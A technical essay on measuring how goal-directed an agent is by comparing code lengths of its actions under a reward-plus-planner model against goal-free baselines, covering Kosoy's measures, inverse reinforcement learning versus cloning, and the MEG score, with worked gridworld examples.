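Orseau and colleagues reach the same limit when they compare agents, described by a goal, with devices, described by a direct mapping from inputs to outputs. For devices they consider a Solomonoff mixture, which averages the predictions of all programs and gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ. Encoding actions with the mixture therefore takes at most ℓ bits more than encoding them with any single ℓ-bit program. They note that the mixture contains an "interpreter" for all agents, so describing an agent as a device adds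 at most the length of the interpreter.

The copying reward sets a lower limit on the gain. If the best program is a deterministic policy that predicts every action, converting it to a copying reward gives a goal code that is longer by at most another constant, c′. The gain of the best reward over the best program then lies between −c′ and c. A soft-optimal version of the copying reward extends the argument to policies that choose actions at random.

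The upper limit makes little difference for short records. If the planner takes one kilobyte, c is about 8,192 bits, while the goal in the twenty-step route gained at most 26 bits. But over a million decisions, the same limit restricts the average gain to at most about 0.008 bits per decision. If the sender and receiver share the planner in advance and the baseline may use it, c shrinks to the few bits needed to call the planner, and there is almost no gain even for short records.

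### Why search still beats a lookup table

Michele Campolo argues that goal-directed behavior has a short description that stays short as the environment grows. Campolo compares a lookup table, which lists an action for every observation, with a policy that a general method derives from a simple reward. Most lookup tables are incompressible. With four actions and n observations there are 4^n tables, and fewer than one in a thousand has a program more than 10 bits shorter than the 2n bits of the plain list. By contrast, the instruction "search the game tree and win" does not change when chess is played on a larger board.

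The constant limit on the gain is consistent with this, because the search instruction is a program too. Suppose an agent in a maze always makes the best move, and each square has exactly one best move. The goal code names the exit and uses a shared planner. One goal-free program lists the best move for every square, and another includes its own one-kilobyte planner.

| Maze | Goal code | Lookup table | Program with its own planner | Gain over the table | Gain over the shorter program |
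|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 by 20 | 8.6 bits | 800 bits | 8,201 bits | 791 bits | 791 bits |
| 200 by 200 | 15.3 bits | 80,000 bits | 8,207 bits | 79,985 bits | 8,192 bits |
| 2,000 by 2,000 | 21.9 bits | 8,000,000 bits | 8,214 bits | 7,999,978 bits | 8,192 bits |

The gain over the table grows with the number of squares, as Campolo's argument implies. The gain over the shorter program stops growing at 8,192 bits, the length of the planner. A large gain over a table therefore shows that some short rule generates the policy, but the rule need not involve a goal. For example, an agent that always takes action A has a very short description in a maze of any size.

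The limit depends on ignoring how much computation a program uses. Orseau and colleagues use AlphaGo's policy network, which plays Go at a high level without searching ahead, as an example of a system that seems to need a goal to describe it. A mechanical description of the network is mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at the game of go" is short. Yet Kolmogorov complexity also allows a goal-free description that contains only the training procedure. Suppose a chess network has a billion bytes of weights, 50,000 bytes of training code and a 100-byte rule for recognising checkmate. A program containing the code and the rule can train the network and then play, so the network's complexity is at most about 50,100 bytes, even if the training takes a year.

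### Prices for time and memory

Kosoy's first repair adds the use of computing resources to the length of a program. It represents a policy as a machine with a finite number of internal states, and the machine's rule as a circuit of logic gates. A program writes out the circuit before the agent starts to act. The complexity C then combines five quantities:

- the length of the program that writes the circuit
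- the size of the circuit, which stands for the computing time per action
- the memory used while acting, which is the depth of the circuit or the bits needed to store the internal state, whichever is larger
- the time the program takes to write the circuit
- the memory the program uses while writing it

C is a weighted sum of these quantities, with the two times replaced by their logarithms. Program length has a weight of 1. Kosoy uses logarithms so that a brute-force search over n bits adds about as much to C as writing those n bits into the program. If each doubling of time adds one bit, searching all 4^20 routes of twenty moves adds 40 bits, the same as listing one route under the random-policy code.

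Planning often takes far fewer steps than brute force. On a 20-by-20 grid, a planner that updates the value of every square 40 times, checking four moves each time, needs 64,000 steps, which adds about 16 bits under the same time penalty. In small gridworlds, the penalty therefore barely raises the limit on the gain. A year of training at 10^15 steps per second adds only about 75 bits, so the chess network's training program would still be far shorter than the network's weights unless memory use were also heavily penalized.

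Kosoy uses C to define goal-directed intelligence, g. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a prior ζ and a utility function U such that, for every policy π′,

if π′ achieves at least as much expected utility as π, then C(π′) ≥ D(ζ0 ‖ ζ) + C(U) + g

Here ζ0 is a reference prior that gives simpler environments more weight, and D measures how far the agent's beliefs depart from it. The inequality requires the complexity of every policy that does at least as well to be at least the sum of the terms for the beliefs and the goal, plus g. This includes π itself, so a copying reward gives a g near zero, because C(U) is about the same as C(π). A policy scores highly only if its goal is much simpler than every policy that achieves it at least as well.

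Unlike compression gain, which varied with the order of moves on the twenty-step route, g is the same for every order of ten ups and ten rights when the goal is to reach the route's final square. It is also low, because the short program "alternate up and right" does just as well, and taking an unnecessarily complicated route does not raise g.

For the goal code, this definition counts the computation needed to evaluate the utility function but not the computation needed to find the best actions. If it also counted planning, the goal code would be an ordinary program with an ordinary running time, and the baseline could copy it with only a constant overhead. The gain can exceed that constant only because the definition leaves planning out. This omission may be reasonable for an observer who already has a good planner, but it may not be for one who has to run the planner for a year.

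### The speed prior and the double charge

Orseau and colleagues consider a different way of limiting computation, the speed prior. It is a computable variant of the Solomonoff mixture that gives slow programs less weight. This greatly weakens the limit on the gain, because a device that contains an interpreter for agents now loses weight for the time the interpreter takes.

The scheme also creates the opposite problem. If any device can be represented as an agent, everything may start to look like one, because the scheme doesn't count the time agents take to calculate the value of actions with the standard method, the Bellman equation. Suppose a device needs 2^50 steps to calculate its outputs, and each doubling of the steps adds one bit to the description. Describing the device directly then adds 50 bits for time. Describing it by its copying reward moves the same calculation into the reward,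 where the time isn't counted, so the device appears to have a goal.

Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by giving a utility function of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−2ℓ instead of 2^−ℓ, so that each of its bits counts twice. This barely affects simple goals. On the twenty-step route, where naming the goal takes 4 bits, the gain over action frequencies would fall from 14 bits to 10. A copying reward of 200 bits would count as 400, far more than the 50 bits it saves on time.

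The factor of two is only an example, and it doesn't fully remove the problem. A slow device with a very short program, say 30 bits, would still look like an agent, because doubling adds 30 bits and hiding the calculation in the reward saves 50. Doubling also penalises an agent whose real goal is complicated. Kosoy's C avoids both difficulties by counting the utility function's own computation, so a slow calculation counts about as much in a reward as in a policy.

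### A prior that no program can compute

Kosoy first thought that g needed limits on computation, but later found a version that works without them. This version replaces C with ordinary Kolmogorov complexity and uses the Solomonoff prior as ζ0. Every hypothesis in this prior is a computable environment, but the prior as a whole is uncomputable. The phrase "the best policy for U under the Solomonoff prior" is short, but it therefore doesn't give a program that could serve as a baseline.

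The standard example of such a policy is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. AIXI starts with the Solomonoff prior, updates that prior on its observations, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computable policy can match AIXI in general, and its score on Kosoy's measure is infinite.

This does not contradict the constant limit, which assumes that the planner is a program. If an agent moves through a gridworld with a known map, a short program can find the best moves, so the gain over the best program remains bounded. The unbounded version of g scores highly because an unknown environment is hard to learn about. This version also can't be calculated from a record, since it depends on the Kolmogorov complexity of every policy that does as well as the agent.

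Kosoy has since developed the idea into the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure, or ADAM:

g(π) = max over U and M of [min K(π′) − K(U, M)]

The minimum covers all policies π′ that achieve at least as much expected utility as π. M is a universal machine, in effect a programming language, that determines which environments are simple under the agent's Solomonoff prior. K(U, M) is the length of the shortest program that outputs both the goal and the machine. The first term raises the score when the goal is hard to achieve as well as π does, and the second lowers it when the goal is contrived. A computable policy can't score much more than its own complexity, so Kosoy suggests reading the score as the number of bits in the policy's description that contribute to its agency.

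A commenter on the proposal objected that a powerful agent might score low, because explicit optimisers are short programs. For example, a computable approximation to AIXI has a complexity of about C₀ + K(Û) + K(n), where C₀ is the length of the general search program, Û is the utility function, and n sets how thoroughly the agent searches. If n is a value of the Ackermann function A(k, k), the agent can search enormously far, since even A(4, 4) is far too large to write out, but specifying n takes only about log k bits.

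The rest of the objection considers two cases for the utility function that achieves the maximum in ADAM. If it is at most C₀ bits simpler than Û, subtracting its complexity from the agent's leaves a score of at most about 2C₀ + log k. If it is more than C₀ bits simpler, the same search program could pursue it directly. Assuming this program would do at least as well as the original agent, the score is at most about C₀ + log k. In both cases, an extremely thorough optimiser scores little more than a constant. The argument is heuristic because the assumption may fail for some utility functions.

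Kosoy accepted the point and regards the version without computing limits as a toy model. A more realistic version would replace K with a measure that counts computation, such as C. That measure would include the AIXI approximation's running time, which is enormous even on a logarithmic scale.

*Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* proposes a similar measure, telos. It subtracts the complexity of the simplest suitable utility function from the complexity of the behaviour, and adds a constant for converting one into the other. Every behaviour is optimal for a utility function that always returns 0, so the proposal also counts the bits needed to pick out the actual behaviour from all those optimal for the same function. Compression gain already includes these bits in the code length of the actions.

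The essay's main example of high telos is an AI that maximises the number of paperclips. The essay assumes that this AI's behaviour is tremendously complex because it can respond to any obstacle. The ADAM objection applies here too. If the AI is a short search program with a short description of paperclips, its behaviour has low Kolmogorov complexity, however varied it looks. The example is convincing only if the measure counts the computation needed to produce the behaviour.

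### Separating the reward from the planner

All these measures assume that the agent tries to maximise its reward, perhaps with some errors. People also make systematic mistakes, so an observer may want to infer the planner along with the reward. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), examine whether simplicity is enough to find the right pair. They assume the observer knows the policy and the environment perfectly, so more data would not help.

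A planner, in their definition, is any function that turns rewards into policies. For any policy and any reward, some planner connects the two, if only one that ignores the reward and always returns that policy. Behaviour alone therefore places no restriction on the reward. Preferring short descriptions might seem to solve this, but three degenerate pairs are always among the simplest:

| Planner | Reward | Why the pair gives the observed policy |
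|---|---|---|
| Always returns the observed policy | Zero everywhere | The planner ignores the reward |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | The copying reward | Only the observed action pays 1 |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | The copying reward with its sign reversed | Only the observed action pays −1 |

In any pair that fits the behaviour, applying the planner to the reward generates the policy. A few simple operations then turn the policy into each degenerate pair, so each degenerate pair is at most a constant longer than the shortest pair that fits. The constant depends on the programming language, and Mindermann and Armstrong assume a reasonable language in which these operations are short. They also show that reversing the sign of the reward, and changing the planner to match, produces the same policy with a description of similar length. An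 observer therefore cannot use simplicity to distinguish a person who wants something from one who wants its opposite and is consistently bad at getting it.

They also argue that the pair people would consider reasonable is more complex than the degenerate pairs, because it has to specify human biases in detail. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair would have to specify how large such effects are and which of them count as mistakes. Judgements about which effects are mistakes vary between cultures and individuals, so the pair seems to contain information that the behaviour does not.

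This part of the argument is a conjecture, weaker than the proof about degenerate pairs. A planner-reward pair can contain more information than the policy and still be the shortest way to generate it. In physics, for example, laws and initial conditions let us work out what would have happened under other conditions, which a complete list of events does not, yet they may also be the shortest description of that list. The true planner and reward might likewise be the shortest description of a person's behaviour, but the pair with the reversed reward would be about as short.

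Compression gain avoids most of these ambiguities by fixing the planner in advance. An epsilon-greedy or soft-optimal planner has only one or two adjustable settings, too few to encode a policy, and the length of a copying reward counts against the gain. The sign remains ambiguous if beta may be negative, as MacDermott and colleagues allow. For their mouse, a positive beta with a reward for cheese predicts the same moves as a negative beta with a penalty for cheese. The observer can rule out one description by requiring beta to be positive, but this assumption about the agent does not come from the record.

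Mindermann and Armstrong call such assumptions normative, because they concern what counts as approximately rational behaviour. Fixing the planner is a strong normative assumption. If a shopper pays more for chocolate after seeing a high number and we assume a soft-optimal planner, we must explain the extra payment as noise or as part of the reward. A planner with a built-in bias may give a shorter code, which would make the comparison useful for prediction. But if a biased planner with one reward and an unbiased planner with another predict the same purchases, their code lengths can differ only in the bits used to specify the planners and rewards.

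Kosoy is more optimistic about inferring goals from behaviour, because ADAM rules out copying rewards and assumes that agents maximise. Kosoy conjectured that an ideal agent's utility function is essentially unique, meaning that any two utility functions with the same ideal policy are locally equal up to scale and an added constant. A reader's question about Go led to a counterexample in which an ideal agent never takes a certain action. An observer can set the utility of everything that would follow that action to zero, and the agent's policy remains optimal. Kosoy agreed that the conjecture was false as stated and suggested that a modified version might hold. For a recorded agent, the same construction means that two rewards can predict the same actions throughout the record but assign different values to situations the agent always avoids.

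## Statistical theory: how the gain depends on data and environment size

If the baseline can run any program, the gain is at most a constant. That limit does not apply to action tables and neural clones, which contain no planner. Their performance depends on the number of parameters they have to fit, the length of the record and the size of the environment. A flexible model needs extra bits to learn its parameters, but this overhead per action shrinks as the record grows. A model that cannot represent the behaviour needs a fixed number of extra bits for every action, however long the record is.

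### What a free parameter costs

Suppose an agent turns left with some fixed probability, and an observer has seen n of its turns. The observed frequency is typically off by about 1/√n, so the record can distinguish only about √n different values of the probability. Picking one of them takes log2 √n bits, which is half of log2 n. A model with d free parameters therefore costs about

(d/2) log2 n bits

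on top of the unavoidable randomness in the actions. *Predictability, complexity and learning* credits the general proof to Rissanen (1984) and to Clarke and Barron (1990). *Higher-order asymptotics for the parametric complexity* (2015) gives the more exact form (d/2) log(n/2π) plus a constant that depends on the model but not on n. For n-gram models, *Codage arithmetique pour la description d'une distribution* (2007) states bounds on both sides. The average cost of learning is at most (d/2) log n plus a smaller term, and it cannot be noticeably less.

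This favours a reward with few parameters. On the twenty-step route, the goal code has one adjustable number, the error rate. The action table has 60, three for each of 20 squares (the fourth action's frequency follows because the four add up to 1). If the agent walks the route 100 times, the formula gives 60 × ½ log2 100, or 199 bits, for the table. The goal code needs 4 bits to name the goal and ½ log2 2,000, or 5.5 bits, for the error rate.

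The formula assumes that no action has a probability close to 0 or 1. An agent that always makes the same move on a square breaks this assumption, and a table that gives equal weight to all frequencies then needs more bits than the formula predicts. For m identical moves on one square, the table's code length is log2[(m + 1)(m + 2)(m + 3)/6], or about 3 log2 m − 2.6 bits, which grows twice as fast as the formula's estimate. After 100 passes, the code length is 17.4 bits per square, or 349 bits for the route, compared with the formula's 199.

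### What a wrong model costs

Let δ be the average number of extra bits per action needed to encode the agent's actions with the best-fitting goal policy instead of the agent's true policy. This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the agent pursues a listed goal and its mistakes are random in the way the planner assumes, δ is zero. If the agent has habits that the reward does not explain, δ is positive and the goal code is misspecified. More data helps the observer find the best available goal and error rate, but it doesn't reduce δ.

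The two costs together give the shape of the gain. Suppose the baseline has d_B free parameters and can represent the agent's policy exactly, as an action table can if the policy depends only on the state. If the goal code has d_G parameters, then after n actions

gain ≈ ½ (d_B − d_G) log2 n − L(r) − δn

apart from a constant. The first term is what the baseline pays for its extra parameters. It rises steeply at first and then flattens. The last term grows at the same rate for ever, so for any positive δ it eventually exceeds the first. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at

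n* ≈ 0.72 (d_B − d_G)/δ

On average, the gain grows until the record reaches n* actions, then shrinks and eventually turns negative. If the goal-free model has 60 parameters and the reward model has 1, even a habit that adds only 0.01 bits per action to the reward model's encoding makes the gain start to fall after about 4,300 actions. If δ is exactly zero, the gain keeps growing with the logarithm of the record's length.

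A weaker baseline, such as an n-gram model that cannot represent the policy, has a δ of its own. If that δ is larger than the goal code's, the gain grows in proportion to the number of actions. This is why a goal that explains even a little of the behavior looks increasingly better than a random policy as the record grows.

On a long record, the gain can correctly be negative even for a goal that explains most of an agent's behaviour. *Higher-order asymptotics for the parametric complexity* notes that choosing the model with the shortest code is consistent, meaning that with enough data it picks the model that generated the record if that model is on the list. When the choice is between an action table and a goal code, it therefore tests whether the agent's policy is exactly a noisy pursuit of a listed goal. No person or animal is likely to pass that test, so their gain would probably be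 negative on a large enough record. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, warn that when every candidate is wrong but some are useful, both code-length and Bayesian methods can perform worse than they should unless the observer modifies them.

### The same route, many times

On the twenty-step route, an agent crosses 20 squares with four possible moves on each, and on 19 of them it makes the best move for one of 16 candidate goals. Now suppose it walks the route m times and makes the same wrong move on the same square each time. The code lengths are

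action table = 20 log2[(m + 1)(m + 2)(m + 3)/6]

goal code = 4 + log2(20m + 1) + log2 C(20m, m) + m log2 3

where C(20m, m) is the number of ways to place m mistakes among 20m steps. The last column of the table below gives the gain for a second agent, which makes equally many mistakes but scatters them evenly over the squares and the wrong moves.

| Passes | Action table | Goal code | Gain, same mistake each time | Gain, scattered mistakes |
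|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 bits | 14.3 bits | 25.7 bits | 25.7 bits |
| 5 | 116.1 bits | 44.7 bits | 71.4 bits | 83.0 bits |
| 10 | 163.2 bits | 81.8 bits | 81.4 bits | 114.6 bits |
| 20 | 215.8 bits | 155.4 bits | 60.4 bits | 146.8 bits |
| 100 | 348.6 bits | 741.6 bits | −393.0 bits | 228.5 bits |

For the first agent, each further pass adds about 7.3 bits to the goal code, because the code models the mistake as a random error that could happen on any square. The action table adapts to the mistake's location, so its tenth pass takes 7.6 bits, its eleventh 7.0 and its hundredth 0.9. The gain therefore peaks after 10 passes, is just above zero after 34 and is negative from the 35th on. The same goal still gains about 3,258 bits over the random-policy code, which uses 4,000 bits for 100 passes.

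The second agent's goal code is as long as the first's, because the length depends only on the number of mistakes and both agents make the best move 95% of the time. But the second agent's mistakes have no pattern for a table to learn, so its gain is still rising after 100 passes. By then the two gains differ by more than 600 bits, though an observer who only counted mistakes would call the agents equally goal-directed.

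The height of the peak depends on how the table learns. Grünwald and Roos describe a common variant for two outcomes that starts each count at one half instead of one. Applied to four moves, this variant adapts faster to an agent that never varies, and the table then needs about 119 bits after 10 passes and 216 after 100. With the goal code unchanged, the gain peaks at about 47 bits after 5 passes and becomes a loss by the twentieth. The gain still rises and then falls, so this pattern is more robust than the height of the peak. Grünwald warns that description lengths become arbitrary when people choose codes by intuition, and the 34-bit difference in the peak of such a small example illustrates this.

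Text shows the same pattern. Van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008), in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*, encoded *The Picture of Dorian Gray* one character at a time with two Markov models. One predicted each character from the previous character, and the other from the previous two. After 100,000 characters, the simpler model's code was about 40,000 bits shorter. From then on the more complex model predicted better, but its total code remained longer until about character 310,000. They call this the catch-up phenomenon and report that it also occurs with other common ways of weighting the parameters.

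Between those two points, the model with the shorter total code is already the worse predictor. One remedy is a switching code like the one Blier and Ollivier use. On the route, an observer could use the goal code for the first 10 passes and the table for the other 90, while letting the table learn from the start. Encoding when to switch takes at most log2 101, or 6.7 bits. The total for 100 passes is then about 274 bits, 75 bits shorter than with the table alone. So the goal is useful for its early predictions, which the plain gain of −393 bits does not show.

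Another remedy is to add the habit to the goal code. Naming the goal and describing the single exception took 14.3 bits on the first pass. If the sender describes the exception once and applies it on every pass, the code needs only another log2 2,001, or 11 bits, to state the error rate, which is zero here. The total for 100 passes is then 25.3 bits, against 349 for the table. A fairer comparison is with a goal-free list of the 20 moves, which also assumes the same route on every pass and needs 40 + 11 = 51 bits. The goal code's gain over that list is 25.7 bits, the same as on the first pass. The gain stays the same however often the agent repeats the route, so repetition adds no evidence for the goal once both codes can describe the habit.

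### A clone is a goal code with a long reward

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that for agents following soft-optimal policies, the action table and the goal code, treated so far as different kinds of model, differ only in which rewards the observer allows. Their β is a temperature, so a higher β makes the agent more random, the reverse of the beta used so far.

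They compare two ways of fitting a model to a record. Maximum likelihood picks the policy that gives the recorded actions the highest probability, and hence the shortest code. Min-max inverse reinforcement learning picks the reward under which the recorded behaviour falls least short of the best achievable, where the agent also gets credit for randomness. Take any class of policies whose log-probabilities are bounded, which rules out probabilities of zero, and give each policy π the reward

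r(state, action) = β log π(action | state)

According to the theorem, maximum likelihood over the policies is then the same problem as inverse reinforcement learning over these rewards. This holds for any finite record as well as in the limit of unlimited data.

The proof works backwards from the last step, where there is no future reward and the soft-optimal value of a state is β log Σ exp(r/β), summed over the actions. Since exp(r/β) is π(action | state), the sum is 1 and the value is 0. One step earlier, every action leads to a future worth 0, so only the immediate reward counts and the value is again 0. The same reasoning applies to every earlier step, so the soft-optimal policy gives each action the probability exp(r/β), which is π(action | state). Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call such rewards myopic, because an agent that maximises them never needs to look ahead.

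When β = 1, the mouse that moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8 has a reward of ln 0.8 = −0.22 for moving towards the cheese and ln 0.2 = −1.61 for moving away. Exponentiating these rewards gives back the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2.

A cloning model is thus also a goal code, but its reward needs many free numbers. For the twenty squares of the route, a reward that copies the action table needs as many as the table itself. The copying reward in Shah's argument expressed a fixed policy as a goal, and the theorem extends this to classes of random policies and to fitting them from data.

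A completely flexible reward does not save parameters either. It has four numbers for each state and time step, one per action. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show which of these numbers matter. An observer can add an arbitrary amount for being in a state and subtract the expected amount for the next state without changing the policy. This is called potential shaping, and it accounts for one number per state and step. The remaining three are as many as in an action table with a row for each state and step. A reward therefore saves parameters only if the observer restricts it in advance, for example to the squares on a list or to a weighted sum of a few features.

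In the converse half of the theorem, which starts from a restricted class of rewards, inverse reinforcement learning and maximum likelihood agree on finite records only if each action has a deterministic outcome. If chance affects which state the agent reaches, the two objectives differ by a term that averages to zero over many records but not within a single record. The reward that inverse reinforcement learning finds may then not have the shortest code. The reward with the shortest code may also be hard to find. In an example with two states, two actions and two steps, the code length is 1.29 nats for one reward and 1.48 for another, but 1.64 for the reward halfway between them. A search that only accepts shorter codes can therefore get stuck near the worse of the two rewards.

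One widely used method restricts rewards to weighted sums of known features and fits the weights by maximum likelihood. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that, for paths of equal length, this finds the distribution over paths that is closest in KL divergence to a uniform random policy while matching the recorded feature totals. Where moves always succeed, that divergence is the expected number of bits saved relative to a code based on the random policy, before subtracting the bits needed to encode the weights. The expected saving is therefore the smallest that is consistent with the feature totals.

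### How fast each side learns

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove how quickly a linear reward with d features approaches the best reward in its class. The excess KL divergence falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is now the number of recorded trajectories. Earlier results for inverse reinforcement learning guaranteed only 1/√n. A prequential code adds up the errors over a record, which makes the difference large. Errors of 1/√i sum to about 2√n, whereas errors of 1/i sum to about ln n.

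In the simplest case, where actions have deterministic outcomes and the true reward is in the class, the expected excess after n trajectories is close to d/(2n) nats. Adding this up over a growing record gives (d/2) ln n nats, or (d/2) log2 n bits. Including a planner in the model therefore doesn't change the usual (1/2) log2 n bits per parameter. The error in the weights also has a proven lower bound of order d/n in this case, so no estimation method can achieve a faster rate in general.

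For cloning, Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove a matching result. If the policy class is finite and contains the expert's policy, then with probability at least 1 − δ′ the fitted policy satisfies

squared Hellinger distance ≤ 2 ln(number of policies/δ′)/n

The Hellinger distance compares the probabilities that two policies assign to whole trajectories, and its square lies between 0 and 2. For deterministic policies on a finite map, the logarithm of the number of policies is the number of states times the logarithm of the number of actions. On the route, this is 20 × log2 4 = 40 bits, the same as the action table needed on the first pass. If each of the 16 goals has a single optimal policy, the logarithm of the number of goal-based policies is log2 16 = 4 bits.

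At 95% confidence, the bound is about 61/n for the table and 12/n for the goals. Since the squared distance never exceeds 2, the bound is uninformative until pass 31 for the table and pass 6 for the goals. However, none of the 16 optimal policies makes the agent's mistake, so the goals fail the bound's assumption and their guarantee doesn't apply to this agent.

The two sets of guarantees need different things:

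| | Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour | Foster and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the observer fits | Weights on d reward features | A policy from a chosen class |
| Does the class have to contain the agent's policy? | No, but the error of the best reward remains | Yes, in the main results |
| Knowledge of how actions change the state | Required | Not required |
| Other conditions | Bounded features, every weight affects behaviour, a positive temperature, enough trajectories | A class of limited complexity |
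| What falls as 1/n | Excess KL divergence | Squared Hellinger distance |

Both guarantees assume that the trajectories are independent samples from one fixed policy. An agent that learns during the record would violate this assumption. The KL guarantee bears more directly on code length because KL divergence is measured in the same units. A small Hellinger distance does not limit code length, since a policy can be close to the agent's and still need infinitely many bits if it gives zero probability to something the agent occasionally does. Foster and colleagues use Hellinger distance because it controls how much reward the clone loses, which is what they were studying.

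Foster and colleagues obtain a rate of d/n, up to logarithmic factors, for policies in which the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of d features. This is the same rate as for a linear reward with d features. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour conclude that inverse reinforcement learning is preferable if a simple reward generates the behaviour but the policy is hard to describe directly. Cloning is preferable if a few features describe the policy and no reward in the class produces it. The sign of the compression gain is a test of which method suits a particular record. Both rates depend on how many features are needed, not on whether they describe a reward or a policy, so neither guarantee gives goal-based models an inherent advantage.

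### Larger grids

The number of features matters most when the environment grows. For example, suppose an agent acts in an open w × w grid with the goal in the top right corner, and the record contains one decision from each of the other w² − 1 squares. Four moves are available everywhere, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it is. The agent always makes a best move. There is only one best move on each square in the goal's row and column. On the remaining (w − 1)² squares, up and right are equally good, and the agent chooses each half the time.

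The action table needs 2 bits per square, as on the first pass of the route. The goal code needs 2 log2 w bits to name the goal square, another 2 log2 w bits for an error rate that turns out to be zero, and one bit for each tie:

action table = 2(w² − 1)

goal code = (w − 1)² + 4 log2 w

gain = w² + 2w − 3 − 4 log2 w

The gain is about 23 bits for w = 5, 420 bits for w = 20 and 10,170 bits for w = 100. It grows with the area of the grid, even though the agent, its goal and the quality of its play stay the same.

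Most of this growth occurs because the table can't apply what it learns on one square to another. A model of action frequencies, which has three free parameters and no goal, soon learns that the agent only goes up or right. On the largest grid it needs about 10,029 bits instead of the table's 19,998, which cuts the gain by 98%, from 10,170 bits to 202.

A cloning model can do better still if its features are well chosen. Suppose it is told only the direction of the goal from each square: up, right, or diagonally up and right. It keeps one set of action frequencies for each direction, so it has nine free parameters on a grid of any size. It has to learn from the record what the agent does in each case. With T = (w − 1)² squares that have a tie, its code length is

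2 log2 C(w + 2, 3) + log2 C(T + 3, 3) + log2 C(T, T/2)

with T/2 rounded down if T is odd. The first term covers the goal's row and column, where the agent always makes the same move. The other two cover the ties. After subtracting the goal code, what remains is approximately 7 log2 w − 8.1 bits.

| Grid | Goal code | Gain over action table | Gain over action frequencies | Gain over clone told the direction |
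|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 by 5 | 25.3 bits | 22.7 bits | 7.6 bits | 8.5 bits |
| 20 by 20 | 378.3 bits | 419.7 bits | 39.4 bits | 22.2 bits |
| 100 by 100 | 9,827.6 bits | 10,170.4 bits | 201.7 bits | 38.4 bits |

The goal saves about one bit per decision compared with the table on the largest grid, but only about 0.004 bits compared with the clone that has the direction feature. A gain that grows with the size of the environment is therefore weak evidence for a goal until the observer has tried a baseline that generalises between states. As Campolo argues, the goal's description stays short on a larger map, but here a short description without a reward compresses the actions nearly as well.

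### Features that reveal the goal

The clone receives the direction of the goal as side information, which its code length does not include. This direction is the most informative part of the goal code, and calculating it requires knowing where the goal is. The last column therefore does not show that the goal explains almost nothing.

Including the goal's position in the clone's code adds 2 log2 w bits and raises the gain to about 13, 31 and 52 bits on the three grids. The gain is still small because the clone only has to learn that the agent moves towards the goal rather than away from it or past it, which the goal code gets from the planner. On an open grid, a rule that follows the direction of the goal is almost a planner. Obstacles would make the two differ, because a planner can find a way round a wall, while the direction of the goal doesn't show which way round is shorter.

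A feature depends on the goal if its value changes when the goal moves and the map stays the same. The direction and distance to the goal change, but the positions of the walls do not, so a model that uses only wall positions counts as goal-free. Wall positions can still indicate where the goal is if it never moves. On the 100-by-100 grid, the goal's row and column both run along walls. A table based only on which neighbouring squares are walls can learn to go right along the top and up along the right-hand side, which cuts the gain from 202 bits to about 71. Records in which the goal moves would remove this advantage, because the right move beside a given wall would change with the goal.

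## Experiments that compare a goal with a random policy

Several experiments on how well a goal predicts behaviour use a random policy as the baseline, which is the weakest choice but the easiest to calculate. The most developed measure of this kind is maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), by MacDermott and colleagues, whose mouse and cheese example appears above.

### How the score works

For an agent with policy π and a known reward,

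MEG = max over β of E[Σ (ln π_β(action | state) − ln(1/number of actions))]

The sum runs over all decisions in an episode, and the average E is over the agent's behaviour. π_β is the soft-optimal policy for the reward. The first logarithm is minus the action's code length given the goal, in nats, and the second is minus its code length under the random policy. The score is therefore the expected compression gain over a random policy for one episode, excluding the bits needed to specify the reward and β.

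An observer who has recorded episodes but doesn't know the policy can average over the episodes instead. This estimate is slightly too high because the observer fits β to the same episodes, although MacDermott and colleagues call it unbiased. If the planner describes the agent correctly, the excess is about half a nat for the whole record, so it matters only when the record is short.

When β increases slightly, the score changes in proportion to the agent's expected reward minus the soft-optimal policy's. To find the best β, the algorithm starts with some value, computes the soft-optimal policy and compares the two expected rewards. It raises β if the agent's reward is higher and lowers β if it is lower. The score has a single peak in β, so repeating these steps leads to the best value.

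With rewards of ±1, the mouse that gets the cheese 80% of the time earns 0.6 on average. The model's average reward is 0 at β = 0. If each update adds the difference between the mouse's average reward and the model's to β, then β rises from 0 to 0.6, then to 0.663 and 0.683, and approaches ln 2 (about 0.693), where both averages are 0.6. If the mouse always gets the cheese, β grows without limit.

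Fitting β also makes the units of the reward irrelevant. If every reward doubles, the best β halves and the predictions stay the same. With β fixed at 1, encoding the actions of a mouse that always goes to the cheese would take 0.13 nats per decision under rewards of ±1, but only 0.018 under rewards of ±2. The mouse would appear more goal-directed towards the second reward, although the preference is the same in both cases.

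Because β can be negative, a policy that minimises a reward scores as high as one that maximises it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by interpreting the score as a measure of how unlikely the agent's performance is to happen by chance, since missing the cheese every time is as unlikely as getting it every time. They add that an observer who dislikes this result can make the score negative whenever the agent earns less than a random policy would.

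The score is never negative, because β = 0 gives the random policy. Its upper bound is the sum, over all decisions, of the logarithm of the number of available actions. For twenty decisions with four moves each, the bound is 27.7 nats, or 40 bits, which is the full length of the random-policy code. An agent reaches the bound by following a unique optimal policy or a unique worst one. The bound doubles if the number of decisions doubles, so scores from tasks of different lengths are comparable only after the observer divides them by the number of decisions or by the bound.

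### When the reward is free

If the observer doesn't know the reward, MEG is the highest score over a class of rewards. In practice, a neural network represents the reward, and the search adjusts its weights along with β. The result is a lower bound on MEG, because the search can stop at a reward that scores better than its neighbours but isn't the best in the class.

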